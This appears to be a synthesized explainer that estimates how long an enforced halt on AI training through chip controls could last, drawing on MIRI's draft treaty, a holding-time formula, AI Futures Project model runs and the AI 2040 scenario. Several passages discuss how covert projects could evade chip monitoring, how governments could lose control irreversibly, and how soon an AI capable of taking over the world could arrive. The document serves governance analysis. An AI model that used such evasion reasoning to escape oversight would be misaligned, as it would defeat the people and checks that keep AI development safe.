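# How long a compute-based halt on AI development could hold: the quantitative estimates

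## What a compute halt is and how to calculate how long it holds

A compute halt is an enforced stop to large AI training runs through control of AI chips. In a training run, computers adjust the internal numbers of an AI model until it performs well. The most capable models require tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for months, so governments that control the chips can cap the size of training runs. The cap becomes less effective over time because researchers find methods that need less computing for the same result, chipmakers build faster chips, and some chips stay hidden. Eventually, someone outside the halt can train a model that once only a leading company could train.

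The halt's holding time is the number of years until that happens. Published estimates range from months to decades, partly because authors disagree about the pace of progress and partly because they have different violators in mind.

### Why chips are the point of control

AI developers need computing power ("compute"), data, algorithms and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares these inputs and rates compute the easiest to govern. A cluster fit for frontier training can cover several football fields and draw as much electricity as tens of thousands of households, which makes it hard to hide. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas a published algorithm is easy to copy and can't be withdrawn. Chips also have known speeds, so an inspector who has counted them can work out how large a training run they could support.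 Few companies can make these chips. Most advanced AI chips come from TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to *Hyperscalers control most compute*, a data study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

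These advantages could erode. Developers may learn to train models across many small sites, and a determined state could build data centres underground. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that the types of compute usable for AI may change. China also has its own chip supply. A November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Outsiders' ability to make this estimate is some evidence that large sites are visible.

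### The reference design: MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed designs for a compute halt. It contains fifteen draft treaty articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose researchers expect catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks). No government has adopted the draft, and its numbers are best guesses.

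The draft measures the size of a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. Member states would ban every run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques from an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. Further training of models that existed before the agreement would have a tighter limit of 10^23 FLOP, because the weights of many such models are already public.

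The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, about 30 models had exceeded 10^25 FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 because they expected models of that size to be harmless with current algorithms, and because the margin leaves room for algorithms to improve.

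A limit on training does little if people own enough unmonitored chips to break it. The draft therefore requires consolidation, which means moving all AI chip clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored data centres. An H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and other chips count in proportion to their speed. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Chips in one building count as a single cluster, as do chips in separate buildings connected by a link faster than 25 gigabits a second, so an owner can't get under the threshold by dividing chips among several racks.

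The limit of 16 chips is a compromise. Hobbyists almost never own that many, and a lower limit would be harder to police because clusters of fewer than 100 chips are already difficult to find. Sixteen chips are also slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, 16 chips need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The treaty text gives states 120 days to register and consolidate their clusters, though an appendix on implementation allows two years for the smallest clusters.

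Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. Monitors would use inspections, cameras and measurements of power use to check that nobody was training new models, and would track each new chip from the factory to a declared site. The draft also restricts research on methods that raise general capabilities or cut the cost of training, on training across scattered sites, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. MIRI includes these restrictions because algorithms could still improve under a cap on chips alone.

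*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes another design, a moratorium on chip production, which rival states could verify from outside because chip factories are few, large and fragile. The paper also separates control of training from control of inference (running a finished model). A cap on training, however long it holds, comes too late if a dangerous model already exists and somebody has copied it. The MIRI draft assumes that, as of August 2025, no such model exists.

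Interest in slowing AI has since spread into the industry. Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *How to pace the US frontier*. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has published its own plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*.

### Three meanings of "holding"

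Whether a halt holds depends on who might break it.

A *small actor* is a company, group or individual with no more chips than the halt leaves unmonitored, which is 16 H100-equivalents under the MIRI draft. Such an actor cannot train a dangerous system when the halt begins. It has to wait until better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous training run to what its chips can supply. The length of that wait depends on technology and can be estimated from growth rates.

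A *covert project* is a hidden state-backed AI programme using chips kept outside the halt. It may have thousands of times more chips than a small actor and may have no need to wait for better algorithms. What matters in its case is whether other governments find it in time. The world had chips equal to around 20 million H100s in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A hidden stock of 100,000 would be half a percent of that, so inspectors could account for 99 chips in every 100 and still miss it. (The two counts are not quite the same. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts chips into H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed, MIRI by their 16-bit speed.)

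For a covert project, the relevant interval is *breakout time*, the time from a group's first attempt at superintelligence to its success. It depends partly on where governments set the cap. A LessWrong post, *AI breakout time*, argues that governments should leave a wider margin between the cap and the dangerous level, because a violator starting just below that level would need only a little more compute to reach it, perhaps too little for anyone to notice. Scher and colleagues considered scrapping chips and chip factories, which might extend breakout time to a decade or more, but judged that monitoring made this more drastic step unnecessary.

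A halt also ends if governments stop complying, even if inspectors have found every chip. Under the MIRI draft, a state may withdraw on 12 months' notice, during which it must surrender or disable its large clusters. The draft concedes that such clauses are hard to enforce and cites North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. Incentives matter more than the clause. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Neither argument gives an estimate in years, and one can't be calculated from the rate of algorithmic progress.

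The three dangers interact. Suspicion of a covert project gives leaders a reason to withdraw, and Scher and colleagues expect them to weigh the risk that someone else builds superintelligence in secret against the risk of abandoning the agreement. The halt ends at the first failure. An estimate of decades for a small actor and an estimate of months for a covert project can both be right, because they describe different failures.

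### The formula

How long a halt holds against an actor with a known supply of chips depends on how much compute a dangerous run requires, which falls over time, and how much compute the actor can gather, which may rise. Four inputs describe these two quantities.

- *D* is the danger threshold: the training compute at which, with the algorithms of the date when the halt begins, a run could produce a catastrophically dangerous system. It is a fact about the technology, unlike the 10^24 limit in the MIRI draft, which is a legal line with a safety margin.
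- *C* is the compute available outside the halt: the FLOP that the actor can put into one training run over a year. It equals the number of chips, times their peak speed, times utilisation (the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice), times the seconds in a year.
- *a* is yearly algorithmic progress, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. If *a* is 3, next year's run needs a third of this year's compute.
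- *h* is yearly growth in the hardware the actor can obtain. If *h* is 1, there is none.

After *t* years the danger threshold has fallen to *D*/*a*^*t*, and the actor's compute has grown to *C* × *h*^*t*. The two are equal when (*a* × *h*)^*t* = *D*/*C*. Taking logarithms gives

holding time = ln(*D* / *C*) / (ln *a* + ln *h*)

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this idea effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. The halt fails for an actor once its effective compute reaches *D*.

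Each part of the MIRI draft affects one of these inputs. Consolidation lowers *C*, the restrictions on algorithm research lower *a*, and the controls on chip design and production keep *h* close to 1. Because the draft defines its cluster limit by computing speed, a chip twice as fast uses up twice as much of the allowance, so *h* is exactly 1 for an actor who respects the limit. Better chips help only those who evade it. No article of the draft can change *D*, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows its value.

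### A worked example

A small actor running 16 H100s at 40 percent utilisation for a year would perform about 2×10^23 FLOP. This is 40 percent of the chips' combined peak speed, about 1.6×10^16 operations a second, multiplied by the 31.6 million seconds in a year.

This example uses an assumed danger threshold of 10^27 FLOP, close to the largest training runs of 2026. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at approximately 5×10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run, while the LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the biggest 2026 models at about 1.3×10^27 FLOP. At that threshold, the actor needs 5,000 times as much compute as it has, and the natural logarithm of 5,000 is 8.5.

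How soon the gap closes depends mostly on *a*. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives three values: 3× a year from older data, 20× as its author's expectation for the coming year, and 60× from one way of fitting recent models. The last two measure catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match capabilities that some model has already reached. A fourth case assumes the halt itself slows research to a quarter of the 3× pace, so that a year's progress takes four years and *a* is about 1.3× a year.

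| Algorithmic progress per year | Holding time with no hardware growth | Holding time if hardware grows 1.35× a year | Extra time if the threshold is ten times higher (no hardware growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the 3× pace | 31 years | 15 years | 8.4 years |
| 3× | 7.8 years | 6.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 20× | 2.8 years | 2.6 years | 0.8 years |
| 60× | 2.1 years | 1.9 years | 0.6 years |

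All these inputs are illustrative. The hardware figure of 1.35× corresponds to the long-run trend described in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, in which the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two to two and a half years. A working halt would be designed to interrupt that trend.

The holding time ranges from two to 31 years depending on *a*, a far larger difference than a tenfold error in the threshold makes at any of the faster rates. Hardware growth hardly matters when algorithms improve quickly, but it halves the holding time when they improve slowly. So a halt that slowed research would depend much more on its control of chips. Current measurements do little to narrow the range. Epoch AI's best guess for *a* is 10×, which gives a holding time of 3.7 years. Its 80 percent interval is 2× to 50×, which gives 12.3 years at the low end and 2.2 at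 the high end.

Smaller differences in convention change the result by months. With MIRI's assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation, the same 16 chips deliver 5×10^23 FLOP a year, the gap shrinks to 2,000-fold, and the halt holds for 6.9 years instead of 7.8. The formula gives the date when a year-long training run could begin, and the finished system arrives a year later.

The calculation counts one year of compute, although an actor could run its chips for longer. A training run uses the algorithms available when it starts, so beyond a certain length, the actor would finish sooner by waiting for better algorithms and then doing a shorter run. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* uses this kind of tradeoff to estimate the longest sensible run. In the simple model here, with constant hardware, the run that finishes earliest lasts 1/ln *a* years, which is about 11 months at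 3× and three months at 60×. One year is therefore a reasonable convention for the 3× case but too long for the faster ones.

An actor with more chips would reach the threshold sooner. The next table shows how long it would take with clusters of different sizes, assuming the same threshold and 40 percent utilisation, and no hardware growth. It also lists the dates by which Scher and colleagues expect authorities to have registered clusters of each size.

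| H100-equivalents outside the halt | FLOP in a year | Holding time at 3× | Holding time at 20× | Expected registration under MIRI's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2×10^23 | 7.8 years | 2.8 years | Within two years |
| 100 | 1.2×10^24 | 6.1 years | 2.2 years | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 1.2×10^25 | 4.0 years | 1.5 years | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 1.2×10^26 | 1.9 years | 0.7 years | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 1.2×10^27 | None | None | Day 1 |

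A covert project with 100,000 H100-equivalents is past the threshold on the first day, so it can start a dangerous run at once with existing algorithms, and no restriction on research would prevent it. The run would still take nearly ten months at 40 percent utilisation, or about four months on MIRI's faster assumptions. Companies use more chips to finish sooner. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, cites an Epoch researcher's estimate that a run of 10^27 FLOP takes at least 200,000 GPUs, but a hidden programme could accept a slower run on half as many. Other governments would have those months to find and stop the project, so the halt's protection against it depends on the quality of their intelligence.

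The formula assumes constant rates, but real progress is unlikely to be steady. If algorithms kept improving at 3× for two years before slowing to a quarter of that pace, the small actor would need 25 years instead of 31. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. The transformer, the model design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed for a given result by an estimated factor of 7.2, according to earlier research cited by Scher and colleagues. Another advance of that size would bring the small actor's date forward by 1.8 years at the 3× pace, and by seven years at a quarter of that pace.

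## The view that a halt on chips and research can hold for decades

The MIRI researchers who drafted the reference agreement want it to be able to last for decades. They base that figure on how long they think the world might need, and nobody has calculated that the controls would work that long. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an earlier paper by MIRI's Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, describes a global moratorium that lasts until the field has good reason to believe it can proceed safely. Barnett and Scher warn that this could take decades of dedicated research.

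Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They plan for a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) is, and governments would also need years to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power. They doubt that AI systems could do the alignment research during a short pause, because early systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly and more capable ones may themselves be misaligned.

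### Why a limit on chips would not be enough

MIRI does not expect chip limits alone to hold for decades. At the 3× pace that Scher and colleagues assume, the largest cluster that governments can safely leave unmonitored shrinks to a third of its size each year. A limit of 16 H100s would fall below two chips after two years, and after five years to a fifteenth of a chip, which is slower than a high-end gaming card. Governments would then have to monitor consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could do this, and think it would be wrong even if they could.

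The safety margin in the draft delays this problem. At 3× a year and the danger threshold of 10^27 FLOP assumed earlier, a gaming card with a sixth of an H100's speed becomes dangerous after about 12 years, unless its small memory prevents the training run. At 20× a year, that takes 4.4 years.

Sudden jumps in efficiency are a further risk. The transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the 3× pace. A jump like that might give governments almost no warning that their limits were failing, whereas steady progress would give them plenty. Scher and colleagues worry particularly about inventions that make better use of the compute spent on fine-tuning or running a model.

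Their remaining worry is that someone will find a way to build AI without deep learning, the training of large neural networks behind today's leading models. They expect alternatives to need far less compute, and they accept that the agreement would not survive if one succeeded. They take the fact that people learn from much less data than AI models do as a sign that more efficient methods exist. The draft agreement therefore lets officials extend the research ban to other approaches, such as brain-inspired AI. It also forbids member states from funding, teaching, publishing or hosting prohibited research.

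### Whether governments could restrict the research

MIRI's optimism about restricting research depends heavily on an estimate by Scher and colleagues that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, few enough for governments to track and interview many of them.

The notes to Article IX of the draft give the basis for this estimate. They add up the contributors credited on six models, including 470 for GPT-5 and 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, and reach 2,708. They then raise the figure to about 5,000, because companies such as Anthropic and xAI publish too little detail for their contributors to be counted. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The notes also suggest that a core group in the hundreds is critical to frontier development. This claim rests on thinner evidence: common belief and an interview in which David Luan, then head of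 Amazon's AGI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge compute budget.

These figures count only people who already do this work or something close to it. The number who could learn it matters more the longer a halt lasts. The same notes put the number of people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI in the millions or tens of millions, and one online machine-learning course has had about 4.8 million students. But many of the credited contributors probably never invent a training method, so the number of people whose absence would slow progress may be well below 5,000.

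*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways governments could check on these people. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be best at exposing hidden projects, while automated review of code and AI use would suit known companies. Inspectors would also check that training runs on monitored chips used only known methods, so a group with a secret invention could not scale it up on those chips without risking discovery. Even without inspections, the law would deter many people. Scher expects effort on frontier research to fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

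Small experiments are much harder to stop. In earlier work that Scher cites, Barnett found that developers had produced about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. In a November 2025 post on covert projects, MIRI estimates from the same research that chip controls alone would block only about a third of algorithmic innovation. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more compute, which makes them easier to detect. A search for a new paradigm might never reach that stage. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it might involve only a few people with ordinary hardware, so the restrictions are weakest against the research that could do the most damage.

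MIRI has not settled what the ban would cover, either. Its team admits in the November 2025 post that it has no specific, workable definition of restricted research, and Scher's 2026 paper leaves the boundary undecided.

The headcount argument also depends on people doing the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A hidden project would then need chips but few human experts, so keeping track of experts would reveal much less.

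### The rate of progress that "decades" requires

No published model derives a holding time of decades from these measures, but the formula shows how slow algorithmic progress would have to be for a halt to last that long. With no hardware growth, a halt lasts *t* years if yearly progress *a* is no higher than (*D*/*C*)^(1/*t*). The table applies this to a small actor with 16 H100s and a danger threshold of 10^27 FLOP. The last three columns compare the result with possible values of today's pace, measured as before by how long a year's progress takes.

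| Holding time | Fastest progress allowed per year | As a share of a 3× pace | As a share of a 10× pace | As a share of a 20× pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.3× | 78% | 37% | 28% |
| 20 years | 1.5× | 39% | 18% | 14% |
| 30 years | 1.3× | 26% | 12% | 9% |
| 50 years | 1.2× | 16% | 7% | 6% |

For the halt to last 20 years, the restrictions have to cut today's pace by about three-fifths if that pace is 3×, and by more than four-fifths if it is 10×.

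For comparison, one guess in MIRI's post is that algorithmic progress might fall to about 33 percent of its current rate if the top 500 researchers stopped working on frontier AI. The halt would then hold for about 23 years if the current rate is 3×, 11 years if it is 10×, and 9 years if it is 20×. The post calls these numbers uncertain gut estimates and adds that governments might need to slow research further.

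Scher's later estimate, that effort would fall to a tenth, looks more favourable. If progress slowed by the same proportion, the halt would hold for 28 years even from a starting rate of 20×. But progress may well slow by less, because the people who leave may be those who contribute least and a smaller field duplicates less work. If progress grew with the square root of effort, for instance, cutting effort to 10 percent would leave progress at 32 percent of its former pace, almost the same as MIRI's earlier guess. Effort would have to fall to 1 percent to slow progress to a tenth.

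If the danger threshold were 10^26 FLOP, a halt could last 20 years only if algorithmic progress were no faster than 1.36× a year, instead of 1.53×. If the actor could get chips that improved 1.35× a year, better hardware would close the original gap in 28 years even without algorithmic progress.

Holding back a covert project for decades is far harder. MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, although that number should shrink as chips wear out. A 20-year halt would hold against a project with 10,000 working chips only if progress stayed at or below 1.11× a year. A project with more than about 80,000 chips would not need to wait at all. A halt could therefore plausibly hold for decades against small actors if today's pace is near 3×, but against a covert project that depends on finding the chips.

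### If some countries stay out

These calculations assume that the halt covers every important country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused, without global enforcement, the next closest actor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues cite comparisons of countries' models by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

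Both estimates give the time a rival needs to reach today's frontier. Superintelligence would take longer, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much longer. The estimates also appear to assume that rivals keep advancing at their present speed, although some might slow down without a leader to copy.

In another November 2025 post, on countries outside the agreement, MIRI argues that a coalition controlling the chip supply could stop such countries from replacing their chips as these wore out or became obsolete. Better algorithms might eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, but a state with few chips would need many years of research to get that far, though the post doesn't estimate how many.

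The small number of experts makes research easier for governments to monitor at home, but it also means that even a few experts moving to a country outside the agreement could greatly strengthen its programme. Under the draft, people from member states could not assist prohibited research anywhere, and MIRI proposes paying former AI developers to do safer work.

### Losses that governments could not reverse

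Over several decades, even a brief failure of control could do permanent damage. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how easily they could recover from each. Four are reversible, including a refusal by states to accept inspections and a lack of credible enforcement. Six are difficult to reverse, among them the spread of untracked chips and the failure of research restrictions. Barnett rates the other five as almost impossible to reverse:

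- continued algorithmic progress
- new paradigms, including methods that improve a model's results by running it for longer
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of AI systems that can operate and copy themselves without human help

A dangerous model is hard to contain because running it takes only a few chips, even though training it may take 10,000 to 100,000. The weights of the top openly available models total about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no known method can prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

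Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Under the formula, if those limits slow research to a quarter of its normal pace and then lapse, one year of research at full speed uses up four years of the halt's holding time. Governments cannot recover those years by restoring the limits.

Governments might not notice the loss, either. Barnett sees no clear points of no return, and thinks that governments may recognise one only after passing it. The medium-sized training runs that the MIRI draft permits would give inspectors some evidence about new methods, but not about what a hidden project had achieved. MIRI's post on covert projects considers testing how far such a project could get by running a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as a covert one might have. The post takes no position on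 this idea, because the shadow project might create the danger.

### Dismantling the chip industry

Scrapping AI chips and shutting down the supply chain, the stricter option that Scher and colleagues considered, might extend breakout time to a decade or more because a violator would first have to rebuild that infrastructure. Others would see the rebuilding and have time to intervene.

They preferred monitoring partly because the world would otherwise lose the benefits of existing AI. Letting countries keep using chips also gives them a reason to join. The draft retains some milder measures, under which officials could cap yearly chip production and would order owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

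The estimate of a decade assumes that algorithms do not improve. If they improved 3× a year, the compute needed for a given training run would fall by a factor of 59,000 over ten years, and two chips could do work that once took 100,000. Research restrictions would therefore still be needed even if the industry were dismantled. Dismantling it would also leave a state with any chips it had already hidden, although the state would struggle to replace them.

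Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last as long as necessary but admit that it may fail. They say that keeping it in place that long may not be practical, and that it is hard to predict how well verification and enforcement would work. In November 2025 they believed the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that further AI advances could weaken it.

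## The view that a halt slows progress about fourfold and buys around a decade

MIRI wants governments to restrict research because it expects algorithms to keep improving under a limit on chips. The AI Futures Project puts more weight on how a compute freeze would slow that improvement, since researchers need chips to test ideas as well as to train finished models. In the project's model, a freeze that starts early enough slows overall AI progress about fourfold.

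### Two runs of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model is a set of equations that forecasts when AI will reach certain milestones. It uses inputs such as the growth of computing power and of the human research workforce to calculate how fast software improves and how much of the research AI systems take over. One milestone is the Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project defines as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The final milestone is superintelligence.

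In 2026 a project member ran the model with compute growth stopped from a chosen date. The freeze covered training compute and experiment compute, the compute researchers use to test ideas. The runs used the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director. The last two rows of the table add up the results.

| | No freeze | Freeze from the start of 2027 | Freeze from the start of 2029 |
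|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder arrives | 2030 | 2039 | March 2031 |
| Time from there to superintelligence | 1.33 years | Well over 5 years | About 4 years |
| Superintelligence arrives | 2031 | 2044 or later | About 2035 |
| Delay to superintelligence | None | About 13 years or more | About 4 years |

The early freeze begins a little over three years before the Automated Coder would otherwise arrive and lengthens the wait to about 12 years, which is the fourfold slowdown. The late freeze lengthens the wait from 1.2 years to 2.2 years, a less than twofold slowdown. After the Automated Coder arrives, the late freeze slows progress about threefold.

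These are two runs of an unreleased version of the model with one person's settings. They give single dates and no range of uncertainty.

### Where the factor of four comes from

AI progress comes from larger training runs and better software. A freeze ends the growth in training compute. If each source supplies half of all progress, the freeze leaves half of the normal pace even when software research continues at full speed. In the model's estimate, software research also slows to about half speed, which leaves about a quarter of the normal pace.

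The estimate for software starts from "research effort", the model's measure of everything that goes into improving algorithms. The project estimates from interviews and surveys that ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort 2.5-fold. Labour matters much less, as a hundred times as much coding labour only doubles research effort. The modeller raised this to a tripling to allow for a larger number of researchers, which the model leaves out.

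| | Growth per year now | Growth per year by 2030 | Gain in effort from a tenfold increase | Resulting growth in effort per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute | 3× | 2× | 2.5× | 1.3× to 1.55× |
| Human labour | 2× | 1.5× | 1.7× | 1.1× to 1.2× |

The last column follows from the others. Tripling compute is 0.48 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, and 2.5^0.48 is 1.55. With middle values of 1.4× for compute and 1.15× for labour, compute's share of the growth in effort is

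ln 1.4 / (ln 1.4 + ln 1.15) = 71 percent

Freezing experiment compute therefore removes about 70 percent of the growth in research effort and leaves about 30 percent. Compute's share of the growth does not depend very heavily on the survey answers. It would be about 55 percent if a tenfold increase in compute raised effort only 1.6-fold, and about 81 percent if the same increase raised effort fivefold.

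Software progress falls to 30 percent of normal speed gradually, because researchers keep the chips they have when the freeze begins and lose only the additional chips they would have received later. Progress then slows because each improvement is harder to find than the one before, and effort no longer grows fast enough to compensate. In the modeller's rough sketch of this decline, progress averages about half of normal speed over the first 12 years.

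A simple growth equation gives nearly the same average. Suppose that software improves in proportion to research effort, that every gain makes the next one proportionally harder, and that progress was steady before the freeze. Software progress after *t* years, as a share of its normal speed, is then

0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × e^(−0.3 × *r* × *t*))

where *r* is the earlier growth rate of research effort, ln(1.4 × 1.15), or 0.48 a year. Speed falls to 76 percent after one year, 63 percent after two, 46 percent after five and 34 percent after 12. The average over the 12 years is 49 percent.

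The calculation leaves out AI systems that do research. They would add labour, so a freeze would slow research less. But more coders would also mean more ideas to test on the same chips, and in the full model extra coding labour alone can never raise research effort more than 15-fold. The modeller thinks these effects roughly cancel out.

The weakest step may be the even split between training compute and software. If software supplied two-thirds of progress, halving its speed would leave progress at a third of its normal pace, a threefold slowdown. The 2.5-fold estimate is also a judgement about small changes from present conditions, but the calculation applies it to a decade in which compute would otherwise have grown many thousandfold.

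### Why a later freeze buys less

A freeze stops compute from growing but does not remove existing chips. If experiment compute grows two- to threefold a year, delaying the freeze from 2027 to 2029 leaves researchers with four to nine times as much compute throughout the freeze.

A late freeze also has less time to take effect. In the simple equation, software progress still averages 78 percent of normal speed over the first two years, and by then the Automated Coder is close. If half of all progress comes from software, the Automated Coder arrives in the equation about 14 years after the early freeze starts and 3.5 years after the late one starts. The full model gives about 12 years and 2.2 years. The equation leaves out help from AI systems, which probably explains part of the difference, since these systems do more of the research in 2029 than in 2027.

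The later step, from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, is still slow even after a late freeze. By then AI systems supply abundant labour, but the compute available for experiments limits what that labour can achieve. The project thinks the model probably understates this slowdown because it leaves out AI systems that design better hardware. In an unrestricted race, those systems would make compute grow faster and bring superintelligence sooner, but under an enforced freeze they could not.

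The length of the delay therefore depends mainly on how long before the Automated Coder the freeze begins, and that time has been shrinking. In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly. One of Kokotajlo's cross-checks, which compares actual progress with the project's earlier *AI 2027* scenario, puts the Automated Coder between mid-2027 and early 2028. No government had agreed to a freeze by early December 2026, and if that cross-check is right, even a freeze that began in 2027 would resemble the late run, with a delay of a few years. The updated model also simulates the training run of the leading AI system, which makes progress after the Automated Coder somewhat slower, so new runs would give different dates.

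### How a freeze differs from a halt

In these runs, companies keep using existing chips to train models and test ideas, both of which MIRI's draft agreement would restrict. By the project's own estimate, cutting experiment compute by 90% would immediately slow algorithmic progress 2.5-fold, whereas progress slows gradually after a freeze. A well-enforced halt should therefore gain more time than these runs show.

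For a small actor, though, the freeze buys less than the factor of four suggests. The quarter describes total progress at leading companies, which lose the growth of their training runs. A small actor's chips are fixed anyway, so it is delayed only by the slowdown in algorithms, which is about half. In the earlier example of 16 H100s and a danger threshold of 10^27 FLOP, the simple equation gives these holding times:

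| Algorithmic progress before the freeze | Without any slowdown | With the slowdown from a freeze | If algorithms slowed to a quarter at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 7.8 years | 18 years | 31 years |
| 10× a year | 3.7 years | 6 years | 15 years |
| 20× a year | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 11 years |

The freeze more than doubles the holding time if algorithms improve 3× a year, but adds only a year and a half if they improve 20× a year, because the small actor then reaches the threshold before the shortage of new chips has slowed research much. These figures assume the actor can obtain every new algorithm. It would take longer to reach the threshold if companies kept their methods secret.

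### Plan A's ten years

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Plan A, an agreement that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors published the plan in July 2026 as a recommendation to the US government. On the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* site, they say they do not expect governments to adopt it, but that the consequences they describe are their forecast of what would happen if governments did. Hamamoto (2026) reports that they put the chance of adoption at between 3 and 15 percent, in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide to the scenario on a Japanese consultancy's website.

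The agreement begins in 2029, about a year before the Automated Coder would otherwise arrive. The United States and China declare their compute, inspect each other's data centres and pause all new training runs, while existing models stay in use. Most other countries join within the year. Research resumes in 2030 under international supervision, and nearly all of it is public. AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and governments then stop raising capabilities for about five years while researchers work on alignment.

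Plan A is therefore a compute halt only in its first year. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and Hamamoto reports that it has 60 billion in 2034, a 300-fold increase. Progress stays slow because governments limit how capable models may become. They also steer companies towards larger training runs and away from better algorithms, which a hidden project could copy. Critics object that so many chips would make a renewed race faster if the agreement collapsed.

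The ten years are thus a schedule that governments would choose, and are weak evidence of how long a freeze on chips would hold by itself. Hamamoto also gives estimates by Eli Lifland, one of the authors, of the time from the Automated Coder to an AI capable of taking over the world. Lifland's median is about six years under Plan A and about one year in an unrestricted race.

### The estimate for a covert project

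The schedule works only if no hidden project outpaces it. One branch of the scenario follows a covert Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's total. About half of the world's AI chips are used for AI research at that point, so the project has roughly 1/200 of the compute of all other researchers combined.

The branch implies that the covert project would build AI that matches top human experts in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044, roughly 14 years after the agreement is fully in place. The authors expect to be very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, thanks to better lie detectors and ways of verifying what chips are doing. They give the project a less than 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough.

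One reader objected that the dates look far too late. Without an agreement, the scenario has superintelligence arriving in about 2031, so the covert project seems to need more than a decade for about a year's work, despite having access to nearly all published research. The authors reply that compute drives most progress and the project has very little of it. Their rule for experiment compute partly supports this. A project with a two-hundredth of the compute would have about an eighth of the research effort, so a year's work would take about eight years. But the rule comes from estimates for a tenfold change in compute, and a two-hundredfold difference is well outside that range.

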